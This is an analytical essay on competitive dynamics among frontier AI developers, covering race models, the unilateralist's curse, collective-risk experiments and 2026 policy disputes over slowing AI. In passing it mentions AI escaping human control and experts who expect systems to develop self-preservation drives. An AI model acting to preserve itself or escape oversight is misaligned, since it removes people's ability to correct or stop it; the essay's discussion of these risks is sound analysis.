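A developer in first place can slow down without losing that place only until the next one catches up. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and its rival keeps its usual pace. If the leader slows to a fraction r of that pace, the rival gains 1 − r months of progress every month and draws level after

L / (1 − r) months

| Lead | Complete stop | Half speed | Three-quarters speed |
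|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |

The leader gives up the same amount of its own progress in every column. With a four-month lead, it can spend up to four months on caution, all at once or spread out, before its rivals catch up. If its rivals learn to catch up in two months, it has half as much time for caution.

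The lag of open-weight models overstates how much a leading company can slow down without being overtaken, because closed rivals are closer behind. thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that in late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's main index at its most expensive setting but tied with its rivals at a lower one. A company tied for first has no lead that would let it slow down, at least among released models. It may have a stronger unreleased model, but so may its rival.

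However, a leader may be able to pause for longer than the lag without being overtaken if its follower relies on copying. Suppose a follower needs four months to reproduce the leader's releases but makes little progress by itself. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after four months and then stalls too. Measurements of the lag show how long followers take to catch up when they have something to copy, but they are weak evidence of how fast followers would progress if they were in the lead.

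The lag also helps people who defend computer networks. AISI calls it "preparation time" because defenders can use a new closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an equally good open-weight model. After that, attacks may be cheap. In AISI's tests, one long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

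### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how much safety teams would choose when racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking more risk. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

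A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, µ, measures how much capability affects who wins. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting safety seldom changes the winner.

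Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader then chooses

s = Δ / e

or full safety if this exceeds 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. To draw level, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both are worth 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by catching up. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the second team would do better by overtaking it.

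In this version, the leader's caution depends on its lead. With n teams, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five. Olson's size formula gives the same result for a different reason, since each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

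| What each team knows | Enmity 1, two teams | Enmity 1, five teams | Enmity 0.5, two teams | Enmity 0.5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In every row of the table, disaster is more likely with five teams than with two, and it is less likely when enmity is lower. When teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team's cuts to safety can cause a disaster only if that team wins, so the more rivals it has, the less it risks by making them. In this case, each team chooses a safety level of s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where µ is the importance of capability relative to safety, e is enmity and n is the number of teams.

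Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's strength. A team that does not know its own strength takes moderate care. If it learns that it is weak, it has little chance of winning unless it cuts safety. If every team's strength is public, even a strong leader cuts safety when a rival is close behind.

Both results have exceptions. If µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities have a 42% chance of disaster, compared with 56% if each knows only its own. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. In the model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than either kind of knowledge.

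Cooperation in repeated games requires developers to notice cheating. Monitoring for it need not conflict with the information result, because the dangerous information in the model is about capability. An outside evaluator can report whether a company is keeping its safety promises without revealing how strong its next AI system is. Developers learn from public rankings how close their rivals are, but almost nothing about how careful those rivals have been. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy can also make teams trust each other less and so make agreements harder to reach.

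The model describes a single race for a decisive prize, which fits today's market poorly. Leading companies had almost no measurable lead over each other in 2026, so with any substantial enmity, the formula implies they should have taken hardly any precautions, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training. The model omits that they expected to release many more models and that their own failures lost them money and damaged their reputations. The model may become more accurate if developers start to believe that the next system will decide the race.

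### Whether computing costs keep the frontier small

Methods spread easily among developers, but chips are hard to obtain. New computing capacity for AI doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a developer that wants to keep its share of new capacity must add about 2.5 times as much each year as the year before. Computing is getting cheaper, but not fast enough for many companies to afford this. Anthropic alone spent billions of dollars on computing in the first half of 2026.

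Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued in September that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them. Google's and Meta's scores make this debatable, but there are clearly few serious contenders.

Export controls raise the cost of entry further for Chinese companies. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres in Asia that rent chips to them, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Tom's Hardware reported that chip shortages and defences against distillation could widen the Chinese lag to as much as nine months. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by 64 days at release, which suggests that the controls had not yet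 had that effect on the best Chinese developer.

Controls of this kind could make a leader more cautious by lengthening its lead, or less cautious by making rivals more hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's pacing plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development". In the example above, if controls raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 and enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.45.

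The high cost of computing limits some dangers better than others. If only the most capable system could escape human control, the risk depends mostly on the few companies that can afford to build it. How cautious the leader can be depends only on its lead over the second-place developer, so developers further behind barely affect it. But if a model at a fixed level of capability is enough to help someone attack a hospital's network, the number of developers that can build one will keep growing as training gets cheaper, however much frontier models cost. A single open-weight release at that level is enough to make the ability available to everyone.

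### Whether developers keep each other in check

Besides helping to prevent a concentration of power, having several developers could make AI safer. Customers and employees can leave a careless company for a better one, and governments do not depend on a single supplier. Amodei adds that well-made AI systems are among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

He concedes that a company does the most to make its rivals' practices safer when it is at the frontier, where it also speeds up the whole field. His account therefore leaves open whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes AI safer overall. That depends on how much safer its rivals' practices become compared with how much faster they develop AI.

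If each developer has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 2% with two developers and about 5% with five. Five would be as safe as two only if the checks that competition provides cut each developer's risk to 0.4%, a reduction of 60%. These checks work mainly on faults that customers or rivals can see and the company can still correct. They are much less effective against secret theft of model weights or a first accident that is already a catastrophe.

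Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce their number. Their model leaves out the danger that a single successful team might abuse its power, so it makes merging look better than it is. But the gain from extra competitors probably shrinks quickly. A second developer gives customers and governments an alternative to the first, while a tenth adds little choice and could still cause an accident.

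## How disagreement about the risk leads to free-riding

Each frontier developer judges for itself how dangerous its next model is. A developer that thinks the danger is small may leave safety work to others without meaning to take advantage of them, because it estimates that the benefits don't justify the work. If that estimate is wrong, everyone else is as badly off as if the developer had been free-riding on purpose.

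### How worried an actor must be to contribute

An actor that counts only its own losses will contribute to safety if

q × r × L > c

A developer expects to gain from a safety effort when qrL > c, where q is its own estimate of the chance of a disaster, r is the share of that risk the effort would remove, L is what it would lose in a disaster, and c is the cost of the effort. Suppose the effort costs 2 and removes a tenth of the risk, and a disaster would cost each developer 1,000. The effort is worthwhile for any developer that puts the risk above 2%. A developer that believes the risk is 10% expects a benefit of 10, while one that believes it is 1% expects a benefit of only 1. If the true risk is 10%, the unworried developer gets protection worth 10 from the worried one while making no effort of its own.

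Two actors can also agree on the danger but disagree about the other terms in the formula. An actor that considers AI very dangerous but expects rivals to keep developing it regardless will estimate that r is close to zero for a pause, and will refuse to pause alone.

An actor's estimate of the risk also affects how much effort it puts into reducing it. Suppose m units of effort remove a share √m/20 of the risk, so that 100 units remove half. If each unit costs 1 and a disaster would cost each developer 2,000, a developer working alone stops at 2,500 × q² units, where q is its estimate of the probability of disaster before any effort.

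| Developer | Its estimate of the risk | Effort it would choose alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100 |
| B | 10% | 25 |
| C | 2% | 1 |

For a total-effort good, A provides 100 units, and B and C provide nothing. For a weakest-link good, everyone's protection is limited to C's single unit, which removes only 5% of the risk. Doubling A's estimate of the risk to 40% would not change that level of protection, but doubling C's to 4% would lead C to provide 4 units, which the others could match. Evidence that alarms only people who are already worried therefore does little to increase protection when the good is weakest-link.

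### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement can cause harm even if nobody is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take some step alone, such as releasing a powerful model, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. If the step is in fact harmful, a mistake by one member is enough for it to go ahead. If each of N members has a probability p of wrongly judging the step safe, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

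1 − (1 − p)^N

If each member of a group independently has a 10% chance of judging the risk low enough to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 41% for five members and 65% for ten. The most optimistic member decides what happens, even if the group's average judgement is very good. For example, many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who did so in 1859, thinking a few would do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may decide the outcome in AI too.

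The 41% figure depends on the actors making their mistakes independently. AI developers use similar methods and tests and hire from each other, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose each of the five has a 10% chance of error, which includes a 5% chance that a shared flaw misleads all of them, and their other mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one takes the harmful step is then about 28%. Commercial pressure raises the chance, because it gives each developer a reason to judge its own model safe.

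The curse also affects agreements that any member can block. If five governments must all ratify a good treaty, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the treaty fails 41% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed three remedies:

- The actors can share their information before deciding.
- An actor can allow for the likelihood that, if nobody else wants to go ahead, it is the most optimistic of the group. In one version of their model, an actor in a group of four should act only if it expects a benefit of at least 1, although anything above 0 would be enough if it were alone.
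- The actors can defer to the group, for example by taking a majority vote. With five actors and a 10% error rate, a majority gets the decision wrong less than 1% of the time.

Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused some genetic engineering experiments until they agreed on safety guidelines the next year. A vote among AI developers would be harder to defend, because it would leave out nearly everyone the decision affects. It would also leave out companies that chose not to build powerful models, so the voters would be more optimistic than experts in general.

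*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted against prevailing opinion have often done much good. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised this objection, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They replied that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too hostile to independent action. The objection is a good reason to let companies try unpopular ideas whose failures they can correct, but a much weaker reason to let them take a step that could kill everyone.

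### Experiments on the chance of disaster

In the formula above, an actor's willingness to contribute depends on how likely it thinks a disaster is. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues tested this with groups of six students in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Each student had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, the students kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all of it, depending on the experiment.

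An equal share of the target was €20, which left each student with €20 if the group succeeded. The table compares this with what a student could expect to keep if nobody paid anything.

| Chance of losing everything | Expected amount kept if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The students were much more willing to pay when the danger was high, as the formula predicts. At 10%, they were right not to reach the target, because avoiding the danger cost more than it was worth. Only the failures at 90% show a collective action problem, because each group would clearly have gained by reaching the target. These groups failed even though every student knew the odds. In a real group, someone who wrongly believed the risk was 10% would have the same reason to hold back as the students in the bottom row,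 even though the whole group faced a 90% risk.

### Experiments on where the danger begins

People can be unsure how bad a disaster would be, or how much effort it would take to prevent it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that only uncertainty about the effort needed destroyed cooperation.

In the experiment, 400 students played a game in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 10 chips that cost €0.10 each and up to 10 more that cost €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. If the group's total fell below a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each version of the game.

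| What the students knew | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both threshold and loss uncertain | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was uncertain and the loss was €15, the students proposed an average target of 166 chips and pledged about 158 in total, but contributed only 77. They proposed more than the groups that knew the threshold, but mainly to encourage others to contribute.

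This happens because one more chip can be worth much less to its buyer when the threshold is uncertain. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the others have contributed 149, one more chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, but the chip costs €0.95 after its €0.05 return. The group would still gain, because the reduction is worth €1.50 to its members combined.

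A chip is worth buying for selfish reasons only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using some ranges narrower than this and some wider.

| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
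|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145–155 game still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. Every group in the 140–160 game failed, although the range was only 10 chips wider. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and don't independently confirm the earlier results.

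According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, later experiments confirmed the collapse but found that groups contribute more when they know a threshold exists, even if they don't know where it is, than when there isn't one.

These results suggest that developers do not need to agree on whether an AI disaster would kill a tenth of humanity or all of it in order to cooperate. A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how much safety work is enough, or at what level of capability a model becomes uncontrollable. But AI may have no single threshold. The students also all knew the same range of possible thresholds, while real developers can disagree about where the danger begins, which probably makes cooperation harder still.

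### How far estimates differ

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median respondent saw a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. Just over half put the chance at 10% or more, and about a quarter at 25% or more.

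Only 10% of the researchers invited to the survey responded, and employees of frontier companies are probably underrepresented. The wording seems less of a problem, since four versions of the question produced similar answers in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that attention to such speculative dangers distracts from AI's present harms, such as discrimination.

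Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's people by 2100. The median was 2% if progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Two people who agree on how dangerous powerful AI would be could therefore still differ fivefold in their estimates of the risk because one expects faster progress.

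Experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of prediction) disagreed less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, while the public gave 35%. Voters may therefore be slower than experts to support costly precautions.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. Those least worried about catastrophe knew the least about concepts from safety research. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it. Of those surveyed,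 43% thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

Some AI researchers are very worried. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

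Others reject such figures. Field cites Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, as believing the risk is effectively zero. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, objects that nobody can prove or disprove the predictions. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, points out that designing a deadly virus is much easier than making one that works.

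Opinion within the field has nonetheless moved towards caution. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI development could accelerate beyond human control. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI development, but they did not promise to slow down themselves.

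The American and Chinese governments both argue that restraint would help a rival. Trump rejected a slowdown in September because it would help China catch up, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. These statements are mainly about r and c in the formula, and none includes an estimate of the risk.

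### Honest, convenient and feigned doubt

Someone who says the risk is low may honestly disagree with others after weighing the evidence carefully. Or they may mean what they say but have been too quick to accept a conclusion that suits them, as a founder might if believing in the danger would mean giving up a fortune. Or they may privately think the risk is high and deny it to avoid paying for safety work, or to get more in return for cooperating.

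All three lead to the same lack of effort, so an observer cannot tell which is at work from an actor's contributions alone. Under the total-effort rule in the earlier example, B would contribute nothing whether it thought the risk was 2% or 10%, because A already provides more than B would if it acted alone.

Internal documents, such as risk estimates written before the dispute, would be the best evidence that doubt about the risk is feigned. International Business Times reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says AI executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear privately. If he is right, their public statements understate what they believe. His account is useful because he worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is only one person's account.

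If money shaped most doubts about AI risk, industry employees would be much more sceptical than academics, who usually have less to gain from AI. Field's results only weakly support this. Industry respondents' agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics, but they were less inclined than academics to call safety work a waste of time. These figures suggest that much of the doubt is honest, although only about 18 respondents worked in industry. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the same question about overstated risks, but their interests could influence them too, because their careers depend partly on the danger being real.

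Worry about the risk can also be convenient or feigned, because a leading company may benefit from rules that hold back its competitors. In The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, argues that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules. A company that accepts costly limits on itself gives better evidence that it believes in the risk than one that proposes limits mainly on others.

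A good way to test a government's stated objection would be to offer an agreement that removes it. If China agreed to a slowdown that inspectors could verify and Trump still refused, his fear of losing the lead would no longer explain his refusal. If the United States offered equal limits that did not preserve its advantage and China accepted, China's earlier complaint would look like an objection to the terms rather than a denial of the danger. Neither government has faced such an offer. Their agreement to discuss warnings about AI incidents suggests that both take at least some risks seriously.

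### What shared evaluations can change

Shared evaluations help most when developers honestly disagree about the risk, provided the evaluations test the point in dispute. Suppose two developers put the risk at 10% and 1%, and both agree that a model is four times as likely to fail a certain test if the danger is real than if it isn't. If the model fails, Bayes' rule raises their estimates to about 31% and 4%. They still disagree, but both estimates now exceed the 2% at which the safety work in the first example was worth doing, so the shared evidence can lead them to cooperate.

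It may not be enough if the starting estimates are further apart, since a developer that began at 0.1% would reach only 0.4%. In theory, fully rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot keep disagreeing, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that real decision-makers often still disagree even after a thorough briefing.

**Convenient beliefs** are harder to change, because someone who dislikes the result of a safety test can usually find a fault in the test. Developers would do better to choose the test and the evaluator in advance, and to write down what result would persuade them to stop. They can still find an excuse afterwards, but others can hold them to what they wrote. If developers become liable for the harm their models cause, they will also gain less from believing the models are safe.

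**Feigned doubt** does not change with new evidence, because the actor already believes in the danger. Publishing the evidence may still help by making the denial less believable to voters, employees or other governments. It can also encourage actors who are willing to contribute. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes an experiment in which communication helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group was falling behind, but did not sway free-riders. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Each signatory can now see that many others share the concern, which they could not be sure of while those views were private.

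Evaluations may also narrow the uncertainty about where the danger begins, but a modest improvement may change little. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, every group still fell short of the threshold when the range of possible thresholds was reduced from 100 chips to 20. Barrett and Dannenberg also warned that signs of an approaching threshold can be false or come too late to act on. An AI evaluation that detects a dangerous ability after a developer has published the model's weights would also come too late.

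## Governments and developers leaving the cost to each other

A government and a developer can agree about a danger from AI but disagree about which of them should pay to reduce it. If each would rather the other did so, both may wait, even though either would act if it were sure the other wouldn't.

### Two players who could each do the work

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game in which any one member of a group can provide something that benefits everyone. Each would prefer that someone else do it, but if nobody volunteers, everyone goes without. A player does better by volunteering if nobody else will, and by waiting if someone else will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does.

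Suppose a government and a developer both want a tool that can reliably check from outside whether a company has stopped a training run. The tool is worth 1 to each of them, and either could build it alone at a cost of 0.3. As with the two countries that could each fund a research project alone, each player does equally well by building or waiting when the chance that the other waits equals the cost divided by the benefit, here 0.3. If both wait with that probability, nobody builds the tool 9% of the time. Both build it 49% of the time, and the second tool adds nothing. Each player's expected payoff is 0.7, the same as if it had always built the tool itself.

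For N equal players with a benefit U and a cost K, Diekmann (1993) gives the chance that each one waits as

q = (K / U)^(1 / (N − 1))

With five players and the same costs, each player waits 74% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 22%. With ten players, that chance rises to 26%.

The government and the developer would do best to agree in advance that the one with the lower cost will build the tool. If they decide separately, the one with the higher cost may be more likely to build it. Suppose the tool would cost the government 0.1 and the developer 0.6. In the equilibrium where both are indifferent between building and waiting, there must be a 60% chance that the government will wait to make the developer indifferent, and a 10% chance that the developer will wait to make the government indifferent. The government therefore usually leaves the work to the developer, even though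 its own cost is lower.

A player can also try to shift the cost by committing first to do nothing, but if both do so, neither builds the tool.

Some people like to be the one who acts. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to every member of a group except one. Any of the others could give up $1 or $4 to help the unlucky member, and only one volunteer was needed. Between 15% and 36% of participants offered to pay at the first possible moment, which the researchers took to mean that they preferred to do it themselves. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the group would learn who had paid. That many eager volunteers can overcome free-riding when one is enough, so a single company could develop a good verification tool out of public spirit. It could not slow the whole industry that way, because that would need nearly every company to take part.

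### When public money replaces private money

If the government pays for a public good, other contributors may cut back, which economists call crowding out. Peter Warr showed in 1983 that moving income between people who all contribute to a public good leaves the total amount provided unchanged. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian generalised this result in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). The same reasoning implies that if a government taxes contributors and spends the money on the good, they cut their own contributions by exactly the amount of the tax.

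The earlier example of two developers that each divide 100 engineers between their own products and shared safety shows how this works.

| What the government does | Each developer's voluntary contribution | Total working on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 | 67 |
| Takes 10 engineers from each developer for safety work | 23 | 67 |
| Takes 50 from each | 0 | 100 |
| Recruits 20 from outside the two firms | 27 | 73 |

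Taking 10 engineers from each developer does not raise the total, because each then assigns 10 fewer of its own. Taking 50 from each does raise it, because neither developer had been contributing that many and so cannot cut back enough to offset the increase. The resulting total of 100 is also the best level for the pair. Recruiting outsiders raises the total by about 7, a third of the number recruited.

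Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, stress that the one-for-one result holds only for changes among existing contributors who all keep contributing. Contributors must also care only about the total, not whether they gave voluntarily. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested the result with economics students in groups of three. Each student had seven tokens, and theory predicted a contribution of three. In one version, two of the seven went to the group automatically, like a tax. Counting the tax, students in that version contributed 0.57 tokens more than the others, so they offset 71.5% of the tax by giving less voluntarily.

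Outside the laboratory, the effect is much harder to find. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a review of many earlier estimates, found that an extra dollar of government support was associated with a $0.64 fall in private donations in experiments but a $0.06 rise in non-experimental data. Heutel found that government grants attract private donations, perhaps because donors take a grant as a sign that a charity is good. The non-experimental results could also arise because governments and donors respond to the same needs at the same time.

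The conditions under which public money would fully crowd out private money mostly don't hold for AI safety. Most taxpayers give nothing to AI safety, so they have no contribution to cut. Public money is most likely to displace private money if it pays for tests that developers would run anyway to sell a reliable product, and most likely to increase total spending if it pays for work that no developer would fund, such as tools for verifying a slowdown in AI development.

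### Each side's request to the other in 2026

In July, employees of the frontier companies wanted such tools from the US government. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, did not ask for a pause, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of one, with support from a third party (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Experts told Nolan that companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

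The signatories disagreed about what to build. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of them. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved. In Diekmann's game, Schulman's approach avoids waiting for someone else to act. It suits the design of tools better than the slowdown itself, because a slowdown needs rivals to take part.

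The government responded in September, after Amodei called for pacing. Trump called the fears a "hoax" (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*) and argued that the United States already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies (NDTV Profit, *'Traitors, Beware'*). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned that hasty regulation would lose the race to China and said he wanted technology companies to lead in making AI safer (KMUW, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to stop pretending they needed permission.

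Some members of Congress disagreed. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted immediate action, and Representative Ro Khanna wanted a full pause on self-improving AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

Each side has reasonable grounds for saying the other should act. The companies say that only the law can bind their rivals. Sacks replies that companies know their systems best ("I don't see what you see in the lab") and that they would face enormous product-liability claims if a model enabled a damaging cyberattack. He is right that a company needs no permission to protect itself. But liability gives a company little reason to prevent a disaster whose damages would far exceed what the company is worth, and no reason to make up for what a rival does while it waits.

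Sacks's advice also fits badly with Trump's main objection. If an American slowdown would let China catch up, it would do so whether Congress ordered the slowdown or the companies chose it. The position is more consistent if the administration expects voluntary slowdowns to be short or doubts that the companies will carry them out.

### Who pays and who checks

Washington had intervened in some cases. Nolan writes that in the two months before the employees' statement, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. She adds that the administration did this with few rules and little transparency. Those decisions affected particular models but gave the companies no common standard to follow.

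The US government's regular access to new models depends on their developers' consent. An executive order Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary review before release, whereas the Biden order he revoked in January 2025 had placed requirements on developers, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The new order calls for a month's access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026)). Senator Mark Warner welcomed the new order but complained that the administration was redoing something it had hastily dismantled (O'Brien, 2026).

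The White House Accord, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, leaves still more to the firms. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced these dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

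- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor its models for unexpected access to other systems.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for its controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The companies therefore choose the auditors and write the standards. They also pay for most of the testing of their models and for guarding the weights, while taxpayers fund the small public testing bodies and the defence of government networks. This division of costs is reasonable, since the companies create the risk, but it leaves the public dependent on checks bought by companies that would often prefer a favourable result. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, considers the question of who audits the auditors a giant loophole in the Accord. Her company sells AI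 assurance, so it could gain from stricter rules about who may provide it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the similar problem of who will pay outside evaluators working inside the laboratories. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn that much from the company's investors, they are hardly independent, but if they earn a fifth as much, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are evaluating. Public funding would make them independent of the investors, but it would not stop them from seeking jobs at the company unless the government matched the industry's pay or restricted such moves.

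### Whether the companies want rules that protect them

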